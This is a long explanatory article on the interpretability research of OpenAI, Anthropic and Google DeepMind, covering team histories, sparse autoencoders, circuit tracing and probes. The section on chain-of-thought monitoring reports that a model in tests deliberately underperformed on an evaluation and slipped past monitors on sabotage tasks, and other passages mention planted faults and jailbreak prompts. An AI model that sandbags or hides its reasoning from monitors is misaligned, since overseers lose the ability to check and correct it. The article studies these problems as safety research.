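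Publication dates are a rough measure of a team's work, because papers can take a long time to finish and OpenAI's researchers may have done work in those two years that they didn't publish. Still, outsiders can only build on what they can read, and OpenAI published little new interpretability research for about two years. The gap would have been a loss for the whole field if Olah and his colleagues hadn't started again elsewhere.

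Some of the tools stayed at OpenAI. Olah's new team needed its own software for studying the insides of large models, because published articles explain a company's ideas but don't include its internal systems. The team built Garcon and published a description of it. Researchers who move to a new company have to rebuild such tools even if they all remember how the old ones worked.

### What happened to the journal

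Distill stopped in July 2021, seven months after Olah left OpenAI. Distill (2021), an announcement that Olah and Cammarata drafted with Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam, gave reasons other than his departure. The volunteers were burnt out. They wanted to mentor authors but also had to decide whether to reject them. Editors wrote many of the articles, which some readers saw as a sign of corruption. The founders had also hoped that a journal would make institutions take interactive articles seriously, but after four years they no longer believed it would.

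Distill's editors recommended that researchers publish on their own websites instead and left the journal's template free for anyone to use. Anthropic's team publishes on its own site, and its work readily reaches other researchers. But the editors had also explained that an article on one organisation's site can look as if it belongs mainly to that organisation, and that co-authors from elsewhere may be less comfortable taking part. Distill had offered a neutral place to publish and, through the Circuits channel, an easy way for newcomers to join in.

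Distill was supposed to pause for a year, but the journal now describes its hiatus as indefinite and doesn't accept submissions. Its old articles are still online, but the field has lost an institution that depended on a few overworked volunteers. Company backing didn't keep the journal running, though its end doesn't seem to have been caused by a company withdrawing.

### The rebuilding

William Saunders joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021 and first worked on using language models to find mistakes in other models' output. He then refined an idea of Cammarata's into a method for getting a language model to explain another model's features. In May 2023 OpenAI published the results of using GPT-4, then its newest model, to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2.

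In this method, GPT-4 reads text marked with how strongly a neuron fired at each word, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on a piece of text. The researchers compare the prediction with the neuron's real activity, and a closer match gives the explanation a higher score.

This was a sensible response to the problem of size. Going through InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons by hand took a group of people, and language models have many more. But the method works best on neurons whose meaning fits in a short explanation, and many neurons in language models have no such meaning. The method depended on OpenAI less than the CLIP study did, because GPT-2's weights were public and outsiders could pay to use GPT-4. Other researchers could have tried something similar once they had the idea.

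The departures from the Clarity team look less destructive here than the two-year gap suggests. The team lost its leader and its momentum, but Cammarata stayed at OpenAI after Olah left, and someone who had never written a Circuits article turned Cammarata's idea into a working method.

OpenAI promoted Saunders to manage four people who studied how a language model's features work in context. They built the Transformer Debugger, a tool for investigating language models, and OpenAI released the tool's code.

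In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which absorbed the alignment team that Saunders worked on. According to Frontier Voices, the new team's plan listed automated interpretability as a key way of checking whether a model was safe. Interpretability was therefore briefly part of OpenAI's most prominent safety project.

### Where people went in 2024

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, three months before OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. The team's two leaders left that May. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, also left that year and now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of AI.

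Of the four, only Leike clearly moved from one large safety team to another. None of them could take OpenAI's unreleased models with him, and Kokotajlo wasn't an interpretability researcher. Counting everyone who left OpenAI's safety work in 2024 as a loss to interpretability would therefore exaggerate the damage.

Former employees' public statements are also an unreliable guide to why they left. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares that might be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI backed away from those terms after her report, but people who had left before then had good reason to keep quiet, so their silence doesn't show that they were happy with the company.

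In June 2024, after disbanding its Superalignment team, OpenAI published one of its largest interpretability results, in which its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract 16 million features from GPT-4. Researchers outside the company would have needed its permission to do this.

Most of that work must have been done before the team closed, so its later publication doesn't show that the research continued. But Leo Gao, who led the project, was still at OpenAI in November 2025, when he was first author of the company's study of sparse circuits. OpenAI had broken up the team and lost the team's leaders, but it had kept some of its interpretability researchers.

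### What the team did under Dan Mossing

Dan Mossing's team has looked for the features that cause bad behaviour in ordinary models, and has trained unusual models that are easier to understand.

The first approach began with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly in general. A model trained to give inaccurate health information, for example, may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity changed most after this kind of training. They then turned those features up or down while the model was running and had another language model grade the answers. The feature that most affected how badly the model behaved seemed to represent a toxic character.

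*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) set out to fix two weaknesses in this method. The method needs two closely related models, one that behaves badly and one that doesn't. It may also never test the most important features, because the features that change most aren't necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour.

Their alternative looks at a single model that sometimes answers a prompt well and sometimes badly. For each feature, they want to know how much less likely the model would have been to give the bad answer if that feature had been at its average level. They could find out by changing one feature at a time and running the model again, but they typically use an autoencoder with 2 million features, which would mean 2 million runs. So they estimate the effect instead:

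$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's internal activity at word or word fragment $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is its average activity over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the model's loss would change if $a_t$ changed slightly. The loss is lower when the answer is more likely.

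Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each extra unit reduces the loss by 0.2. The formula gives $-(-0.2)\times 3=0.6$, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the bad answer less likely. A feature already at its average would score zero, however strongly it could have affected the answer, so the method picks out only features that did contribute. The researchers average the scores over the prompt, subtract the scores for a good answer to the same prompt, and repeat the process for many pairs of answers.

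They tried it on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more generally, and they used 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they used 148 pairs. For each model, they tested the 100 highest-scoring features by changing their levels directly. Compared with the 100 features the earlier method chose, more of these changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

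The same feature ranked first for both models. Turning it up in models that had been behaving well increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement of users' beliefs by 40%. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on heated political argument and turning it up produced violent and extreme language.

The result is useful because two faults that look unrelated may have a common cause that developers can monitor. But it covers only two models, and turning a feature up artificially is a cruder intervention than anything that happens in normal use. GPT-5 graded the answers in the first experiment and described what the feature meant, so some of the evidence depends on another model's judgement. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the estimate can be poor where the gradient changes quickly, and mention more accurate versions that other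 researchers have developed.

The second approach is the sparse-circuits work that produced the quotation-mark circuit. Gao and his colleagues took a set of simple tasks and, for each one, cut one of their sparse models down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks of any kind and another distinguishes single from double. Much later, in layer 10, an attention operation, which lets the model use earlier text, copies the quotation mark. The team could only partly explain other behaviours, such as how a model tracks a variable's type in a program.

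For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger sparse models combined simplicity and capability better, which OpenAI takes as a sign that models could become both capable and easy to interpret. But sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run for what they can do. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team's summary of the work, says the method is unlikely ever to be used to train frontier models directly. The researchers hope either to make the training more efficient or to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models.

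If OpenAI closed the team, the sparse-circuits research would be much easier to continue elsewhere than the search for causes of faults in OpenAI's unreleased models. Outsiders with enough money could train their own small sparse models without any of OpenAI's secrets, but they would need the company's permission to investigate a fault in an unreleased model.

### Reading what models write

OpenAI has also relied on reading its models' reasoning to understand them, without looking at neurons. Since late 2024 it has produced reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. People or other models can check this text for signs of deception, cheating or a plan to do harm.

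In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its training works (Pachocki 2026, *An Alien Mind*). He explained that developers reward a model for getting the right result but don't reward or punish its written reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. If they punished bad thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first model trained this way, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect the reasoning from that kind of pressure, and secondarily to keep competitors from copying the model.

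Chain-of-thought monitoring complemented the work of Mossing's team but also competed with it for attention. In November 2025 OpenAI described this monitoring as immediately useful and mechanistic interpretability as less useful so far. It also said that relying entirely on written reasoning was "a brittle strategy", while reverse engineering could in principle give a more complete explanation. A company with urgent safety problems can reasonably put more effort into the method that works today, but that method may stop working before the alternative is ready.

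Gizmodo points out that a 2025 paper co-written by Pachocki had already called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that this monitoring had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

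These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so they don't show that Astra does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and says that Astra is better behaved overall than its predecessor. But because Astra is also harder to check, OpenAI has to rely more on its good behaviour in untested situations. OpenAI concludes in its overview that the results underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond chains of thought.

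Pachocki gives several reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at controlling their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing anything down. None of these reasons is specific to OpenAI, so other companies may face the same difficulty.

Astra's design may add to it. An ordinary language model passes information through each layer once before producing the next piece of text, but Astra first sends some of it back through earlier layers. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a 100-layer network used twice might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer one and cost less to run. But more of the reasoning then happens where nobody can read it. Pachocki replied that the computational depth of OpenAI's current models,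 including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Even if he is right about Astra, a future model could repeat the loop many more times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this was their real worry, because other companies might copy the design and take it further. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had been pressing for commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on the subject, according to a comment quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The three believe OpenAI fired them because of this campaign. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI suspected them of leaking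 details of its models' designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. Either way, the researchers can take their knowledge of monitoring to another employer, but they can no longer argue inside OpenAI about how it designs its next model. A list of their later jobs wouldn't show this loss of influence.

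### The team in late 2026

OpenAI still has an interpretability team, within Safety Systems. The growing problems with monitoring models' written reasoning should make the team more important. Pachocki says OpenAI is pursuing monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity, to be used alongside chain-of-thought monitoring. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring.

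Mechanistic interpretability may not be ready to take over. Understanding AI's article says the field has produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models. The "provocative" feature is a promising lead for such a technique, but finding a feature behind two known faults is easier than noticing a fault nobody has thought to look for.

The team also has to compete for resources. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing power, and those who didn't work on language models often got too little or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account, saying long-term research still received most of the company's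 computing power and investment. The article doesn't mention interpretability, and the team does study language models. But if the employees are right, work on large sparse models that will never become products seems likely to suffer.

OpenAI has started to bring in outside help through its November agreement with Goodfire. According to IT之家, the two companies had earlier discussed an acquisition worth more than $5 billion. Goodfire's access to signals from models in training is close to what the Clarity team had with CLIP. Cammarata's essay also came from Goodfire, so some of the thinking that began on Olah's team now continues at an outside company that needs OpenAI's agreement to study its models.

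## Anthropic's team grew and changed its methods

Anthropic's interpretability team has had much steadier backing than OpenAI's. Chris Olah helped found Anthropic and has stayed as it grew from 17 people in 2021 to about 5,300 by the end of September 2026. The later figure comes from Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's stock-market listing documents. If secure teams stick to their plans, this team should have stuck to its own.

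The team kept the same goal for about five years but changed its methods whenever one stopped working or a better one appeared. In 2026, when Anthropic had more money than ever, the team changed its goal too.

### Eighteen people, and then no count

Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the new company's direction and focused it on language models. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 to build AI systems that people could better understand and control. When it raised another $580 million in April 2022, the whole company had around 40 people, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

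Olah advertised for researchers in July 2023. Most of his team had come from other fields, such as physics, biology and neuroscience, and one recruit had paused a PhD to join full time. Anthropic was therefore bringing new people into interpretability as well as taking them from universities.

By April 2024 the team was big enough to have three subteams. In its job advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic said that running a larger team took engineering, research, project management and people management, which it thought was too much for one person. So it paired each manager with a technical lead, and the manager wasn't mainly responsible for choosing the research.

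Anthropic's only dated headcount for its interpretability team is in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), a recruitment post from 13 June 2024. The team had 18 members in five cities and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, which would have brought it to 25.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | Everyone at Anthropic |
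| April 2022 | About 40 | Everyone at Anthropic |
| April 2024 | 3 | Interpretability subteams |
| June 2024 | 18 | Members of the interpretability team |
| 2025 | 27 | Authors of the study that traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | Everyone at Anthropic |

The rise from 18 members to 27 authors suggests that the team grew, but it doesn't show by how much. Some authors may have belonged to other Anthropic teams, and the list wouldn't include interpretability researchers who were busy with other projects. Anthropic also says the borders between its teams are porous, which makes author lists an even less reliable guide to team membership.

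Anthropic's interpretability team was still recruiting scientists and engineers in January 2026, though it had no openings for managers, according to the company's job advertisement *Research Manager, Interpretability*. Anthropic calls Olah "our research lead" in the same advertisement, which is better evidence of his role than the press descriptions.

The interpretability team has grown, but it is now a small part of Anthropic. A team of 100 would be less than 2% of the company's staff, a smaller share than two full-time interpretability researchers would have been in 2021.

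### Small models and a large obstacle

In its first major paper, in December 2021, the team set out a mathematical framework for reverse engineering language models and tried it on very small ones. Amodei recalls that the team quickly found mechanisms for copying text and matching sequences.

In March 2022 the team proposed that one such mechanism, the induction head, was the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without any change to its parameters. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies the word that came after it. If an article mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again later, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. This works for invented names too, so the model doesn't need to have memorised them.

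The team also reported that language models go through a previously unknown abrupt change during training. This fitted Olah's suspicion, from the year before, that sudden jumps in a model's abilities come from sudden changes in its circuits.

But most individual neurons made no sense. Amodei writes that this blocked progress for a while, and the team spent much of 2022 and 2023 working on the suspected cause, superposition.

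A little geometry shows why a network might store more concepts than it has neurons. Give each concept $i$ a direction $d_i$ of length 1 in the space of neuron activity, and let $f_i$ be how strongly the concept is present. The network's activity is the sum of the active concepts, $x=\sum_j f_j d_j$. To read concept $i$ back out, multiply $x$ by its direction:

$$d_i\cdot x=f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}f_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

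The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but with two neurons there can be only two such directions.

Three concepts can fit into two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that $d_i\cdot d_j=-0.5$ for every pair. If one concept is present at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that ignores negative readings recovers the right answer exactly. If two concepts are present, the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is zero.

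The trick works when concepts rarely appear together, as is the case in ordinary text. A sentence about mortgages, for example, usually doesn't mention lemons, the Golden Gate Bridge or Spider-Man. The network can represent more concepts this way, but it makes occasional errors, and anyone who looks at a single neuron sees a mixture of concepts. In September 2022 the team published a paper on toy models that were small enough for it to fully understand where such mixtures come from.

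A few months before that, the team had tried changing the model instead of untangling it. It replaced the activation function, which determines how strongly a neuron responds to its inputs, and the share of neurons that people could understand went up. The approach resembles OpenAI's later work on sparse models and has the same drawback, since it doesn't help people understand a model already trained in the usual way.

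Other projects from this period seem to have been driven by curiosity alone. In January 2023 the team extended its toy models to study overfitting, in which a network memorises its training data instead of learning general rules. In March it investigated why certain coordinates in a language model's internal activity mattered more than others, although the mathematical theory gave no reason for them to. The *Transformer Circuits Thread* provisionally attributes this to a quirk of Adam, a standard training algorithm. None of this work had an obvious use in a product. At least in those years, the company funded basic research that a good university department might have been proud of.

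A university department could also have afforded the team's early work. Anthropic says its early papers needed relatively little engineering, and researchers elsewhere can train toy models themselves. If the company had closed the team in early 2023, outsiders could have continued most of its published work.

### Sparse autoencoders needed engineers

That changed with the sparse autoencoder. Amodei says the idea came from an existing technique in signal processing, and that others found the same use for it in parallel. In October 2023 the team published its results from a one-layer language model, about the simplest kind. The model's neurons were mixtures of features, and the autoencoder split the model's activity into many separate features that people could interpret.

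The team didn't know at first whether this would work, so it ran small experiments and built the infrastructure for larger ones only after it grew more confident. Anthropic describes this as its general practice, because many research ideas fail and it would be wasteful to build expensive systems before testing them.

The post about engineering gives an example of what the larger experiments involved. A sparse autoencoder learns from records of another model's activity, which have to be shuffled or it will learn patterns that come only from their order. At first all the data fitted on one GPU and was trivial to shuffle. For the one-layer model, the team had 100 billion records of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

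Anthropic's original method for shuffling data split the output among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset to pick out its share. If each job can hold 100 gigabytes, shuffling 100 terabytes takes 1,000 jobs, which together read 100,000 terabytes. The shuffle took hours at first and later took days.

The replacement splits the shuffle among many jobs. Each job takes one slice of the data, shuffles it and deals it into 100 files. Together, the files numbered 1 hold the records for the first hundredth of the final order, but those records still need shuffling. Each pass makes the groups left to shuffle 100 times smaller, until each fits in one machine's memory. By Anthropic's figures, two passes can handle 10 terabytes and three can handle 1,000. The 100 terabytes would take three passes, which means reading about 300 terabytes instead of 100,000.

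None of this was secret or even new. The team got the basic method from a public blog post by the trading firm Jane Street, but engineers still had to build it, and then build what came next. Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the main bottlenecks in interpretability. Its job advertisement a year later, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, mentions petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of model activity.

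In May 2024 the team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several orders of magnitude larger than the one-layer model, and found tens of millions of features. Showing people what those features respond to was another large job. The team ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. For each feature, the team kept the examples that activated it most, along with ten times as many chosen at random from the other examples that did. The random examples matter because the strongest ones can make a feature's meaning look clearer than it is, as researchers found with the "God" feature.

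Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, and the team published its study of Sonnet about two months later. Olah had feared a much longer lag for safety teams that don't work closely with the people training the models, so the short delay is a point in favour of doing the research at the companies that train them. But this is only one case, and Sonnet was a mid-sized model.

This work needs much more computing power and many more engineers than the toy models did. A student with a couple of GPUs could no longer do the kind of interpretability research that Anthropic became best known for, so the field came to depend more on the company.

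### From features to circuits to sentences

A list of 30 million features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so in 2025 the team traced how features affect one another.

Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature through a circuit that represents location, and "Texas" combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The model therefore works out the state before the answer. Nobody could have told from its output alone whether it did this or had memorised the answer to the whole question. The team used the same approach to show a model planning ahead for rhymes in a poem and using shared concepts across languages.

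The method was slow. When Amodei wrote his essay, the team was finding circuits by hand and had found only a small number of the millions it expected a model to contain. If Sonnet contains a billion or more concepts, as he suggested, the features found in it are at most about 3% of them.

In 2021 Olah suggested to 80,000 Hours that society might pay for large amounts of human labour to audit networks if the stakes were high enough. The team later began using an AI system to label features, which was cheaper than human labour, and was also working on automating the search for circuits. Both methods require researchers to trust the descriptions that one model produces of another.

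The work featured on the team's page in November 2026 goes further in this direction. Anthropic describes natural language autoencoders as a way of training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, which gives researchers sentences instead of a long list of feature strengths. The danger is that a fluent sentence can be wrong, and a reader may find it more convincing than an equally wrong list of numbers.

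Another study reports a "global workspace" in Claude, a term from a theory of consciousness in which a small shared store makes information available to the rest of the mind. According to Anthropic, Claude's workspace holds content that doesn't appear in its output. If this is right, developers could monitor the workspace as it becomes harder to supervise models by reading their written reasoning. Such monitoring could be useful whether or not the resemblance to a mind is real.

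The team has also studied how concepts of emotions work inside language models, starting from the observation that all modern models sometimes act as if they have emotions. This work is further from reverse engineering in the old sense, because the researchers are trying to find out what a known kind of behaviour depends on, and they can make progress without a full map of the network.

### The goal outlasted the methods, until 2026

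The team described its purpose in almost the same words throughout these changes. In April 2024 Anthropic called interpretability one of its "core research bets" on AI safety and said that understanding models mechanistically was the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* made the same claim in January 2026.

However, job advertisements are poor evidence of what a team thinks. The 2026 advertisement repeats a long passage, including a stray quotation mark, from the advertisement for engineers that was online in June 2025. It also still describes the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the team's most recent work. The goal may not have changed, or nobody may have updated the page.

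By November 2026 Anthropic was saying that the team's early research had focused on mapping models' internal mechanisms, but that the team now increasingly applied its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. The following month Jack Lindsey announced the move to work with a horizon of 18 months or less.

The change was more gradual than the announcement suggested. By mid-2025 the team often worked with Anthropic's Alignment Science and Societal Impacts teams to make the company's models safer. It also had a project on model design with the Pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training. Researchers outside a company can't take part in that kind of project, which is one of the better reasons for a company to have its own interpretability team.

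Lack of money doesn't explain the change. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, and its interpretability team doesn't seem to have struggled for computing power as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. The team's research programme changed even though the company had evidently supported the team generously for five years.

Outsiders who were counting on the original programme are left in much the same position as if its funding had run out. But Olah never treated complete understanding as the only worthwhile result. In 2021 he called it the most extreme kind of success and described lesser ones. Researchers might understand one part of a model well enough to tell whether it was being manipulative at that moment. Failing that, they might catch problems some of the time, which would give developers a chance to start again instead of releasing the model, and would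 show how common such problems were as models became more powerful.

The team's new priorities look a lot like these fallback positions. Choosing them means the team expects more in the next year or so from partial understanding than from continuing towards full understanding, though it doesn't prove that the original plan failed.

### A deadline of 2027

Amodei may have made some such change likely by setting a deadline. He wrote in his essay that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A team that has found perhaps 3% of a model's features, and a handful of its millions of circuits, can't plausibly find the rest in two years. It might still learn to detect most problems if the important ones leave traces that are easy to find, so anyone who took the deadline seriously had a reason to look for those traces first.

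Nobody can check the goal as he worded it, because "most" means more than half of an unknown total. Developers don't have a list of everything wrong with a model, and the faults they most need to find are the ones they don't know about.

One way around this is to plant the faults. Anthropic had a "red team" introduce a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and asked several "blue teams" to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. If Anthropic did this with 20 faults and the blue teams found 15, it could report a detection rate of 75%.

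The exercise is a fair test of whether the tools can help. It is weaker evidence that they are needed, because a blue team might have succeeded without them. Anthropic would have to compare teams that had the tools with teams that didn't. The blue teams also knew there was a fault to find, whereas nobody tells investigators about a fault that arises by accident in training. Such a fault may also be harder to find than one that a colleague planted.

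In November 2026 Anthropic said its techniques were "making it easier to detect unsafe behavior or dishonest reasoning". That is progress, but it is far short of the goal of reliably detecting most problems. Lindsey's window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so some of the work he has in mind would arrive after the deadline even if it all went to plan.

The deadline matters because Amodei wanted scans of a model's internals to affect which models Anthropic releases. In 2024 the team was already planning its research around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed Anthropic to reaching certain safety milestones before developing or deploying models above given levels of capability.

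For a scan to affect a release, though, somebody has to decide in advance what result would stop the release. Amodei argued in the same essay that governments shouldn't require such scans yet, because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. A company that wants to bind itself has the same problem. Without a pass mark, executives would weigh a worrying scan against everything else, including the cost of a delay. Anthropic also writes its own scaling policy, so it can revise the commitments that a team has planned around.

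### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). People who already doubted company backing for interpretability research have another reason to worry, because public shareholders may not support research that earns nothing.

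Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's co-founders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Olah is one of the co-founders, so the group with the controlling vote includes an interpretability researcher.

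This makes the team safer from outsiders but more dependent on a few people. Zvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. If he's right, the current arrangement protects interpretability for as long as the founders care about it.

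The law adds little protection. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That wording is so broad that directors could probably defend either doubling the interpretability team or closing it. The L.A. Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the 318-page prospectus, but Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that it can't assure them it will achieve that purpose. Such warnings are common in prospectuses, so this one doesn't reveal much about the company's intentions.

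Salaries are unlikely to be the reason for any cut. In January 2026 Anthropic offered interpretability scientists $315,000 to $560,000 a year. A hundred people at the top of that range would cost $56 million a year, about 0.3% of the $16.96 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Shares and other benefits would add to the total, but not enough to change this conclusion.

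Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit in the second. A chip that is training a sparse autoencoder can't serve paying customers at the same time, and an engineer who can shuffle petabytes of data is useful to almost every other team in the company. If commercial pressure reaches the interpretability team, the team will probably wait longer for chips or lose colleagues to other projects, and neither would appear in a headcount or a public announcement.

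The listing may also affect whether people stay. Most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, to sell most of their shares, and the co-founders have to wait up to a year. After that, some of the team's longest-serving researchers may be rich enough to work wherever they like, including at a university or on their own, but they would need Anthropic's agreement to get access to Claude's internals.

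## Google DeepMind's change of direction and who decided it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse engineering about a year before Anthropic's team announced a similar move. It also published much more of the evidence behind its decision, including an experiment in which the tool it had spent a year on performed worse than a much simpler one. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of telling whether the team's results or its managers led to the change than they do with OpenAI or Anthropic.

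### A small team that started from Anthropic's ideas

Neel Nanda joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and was running the interpretability team within months. He had studied language models at Anthropic under Chris Olah and had created TransformerLens, a widely used software library for mechanistic interpretability, according to Longterm Wiki's *About Neel Nanda*. He also does a lot of his work in public. Hindustan Times' *How Neel Nanda came to lead a Google DeepMind team at just 26* mentions a three-hour, unedited video of him reading an AI paper, which drew more than 30,000 views.

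The team's early plans drew heavily on the work of Anthropic, his former employer. In April 2024, six months after Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder results, Google DeepMind's team published informal research notes inspired by Anthropic's monthly ones. It said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on the autoencoders.

Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* shows that seven people signed those notes. Eight people, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, signed *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the March 2025 report that turned against sparse autoencoders. Six names appear on both lists. Author lists aren't headcounts, so these two only suggest that the team was small. But they do rule out the explanation that Google changed direction by replacing believers with sceptics, since most of the people who had backed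 sparse autoencoders also signed the report on their poor results.

### A year with the wrong measure

Nanda says his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The work produced Gemma Scope, a collection of them for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind released the autoencoders already trained, so other researchers did not have to train their own.

The team was also trying to improve the autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features, and it found designs that scored higher. Although nobody expected perfect reconstruction, the team didn't know how much error was tolerable or what new uses a smaller error would make possible.

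Scores for how interpretable the features were also had a problem. Researchers usually score a description of each feature, much as OpenAI did for GPT-2's neurons, and average the scores. Smith and colleagues describe an autoencoder that would score well this way but be nearly useless. Most of its features would each recognise one specific pair of words, which is easy to describe. Only the few remaining features would rebuild the model's activity, and nobody would understand them. The researchers recommend weighting each feature by how often it fires, so that these few would count for more in the average.

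Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024. According to his MATS profile, he became pessimistic about ambitious interpretability in the middle of that year. Around then the team stopped asking whether autoencoders were on course to break a model down completely and started asking what they could be used for.

### Detecting harmful intent

The team chose a practical task, detecting from a model's internal activity whether a user was asking for something harmful. The label depended on the request, not the model's answer, so a harmful request still counted as harmful even if the user had tricked the model into helping.

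They ran the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion parameters. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to bypass a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also turned some alarming requests into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. A probe that only detected dangerous words would misclassify these.

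There were 4,046 training prompts and 1,014 more of the same kind for checking. Another 3,850 came from different sources and used different tricks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. This unfamiliar set mattered most because people who want to misuse a model will keep inventing new tricks.

The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which reads all of the model's activity at one layer, with a sparse probe, which reads only a few of the features that an autoencoder has found there. The researchers expected the ordinary probe to do well on familiar prompts but thought the sparse one might do better on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary probe has so many inputs that it can fit accidents of the training data. A probe limited to a handful of meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less prone to this.

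They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe reads | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
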